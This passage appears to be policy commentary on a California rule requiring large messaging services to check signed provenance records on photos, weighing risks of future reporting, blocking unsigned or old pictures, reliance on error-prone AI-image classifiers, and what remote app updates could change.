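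California's rule seems to require large messaging services to run the check without requiring them to report what it finds. This does users little immediate harm, but it removes their only direct way to refuse a later change. If the check were optional, users would turn it off once the app began to report them, so the company would have a reason not to.

Blocking could do serious harm even without reporting. Most photographs on people's phones have no signed record. An app that refused to send pictures without one would stop a witness who had removed the record to stay anonymous, but would allow AI-generated pictures with signed records. It would also block nearly every old family photograph. A legislature would probably see the absurdity and require blocking only for pictures that a classifier flagged as AI-made. Software that makes many mistakes would then control which pictures people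 could send in private conversations.

An app that reads signed records needs remote updates, because it must add certificates when companies join the standard and reject stolen keys. The danger depends on what an update can change. An updated neural network can make an app recognise faces, while an updated list of signers can only change which records the app trusts. Users would receive either one as a routine overnight download.
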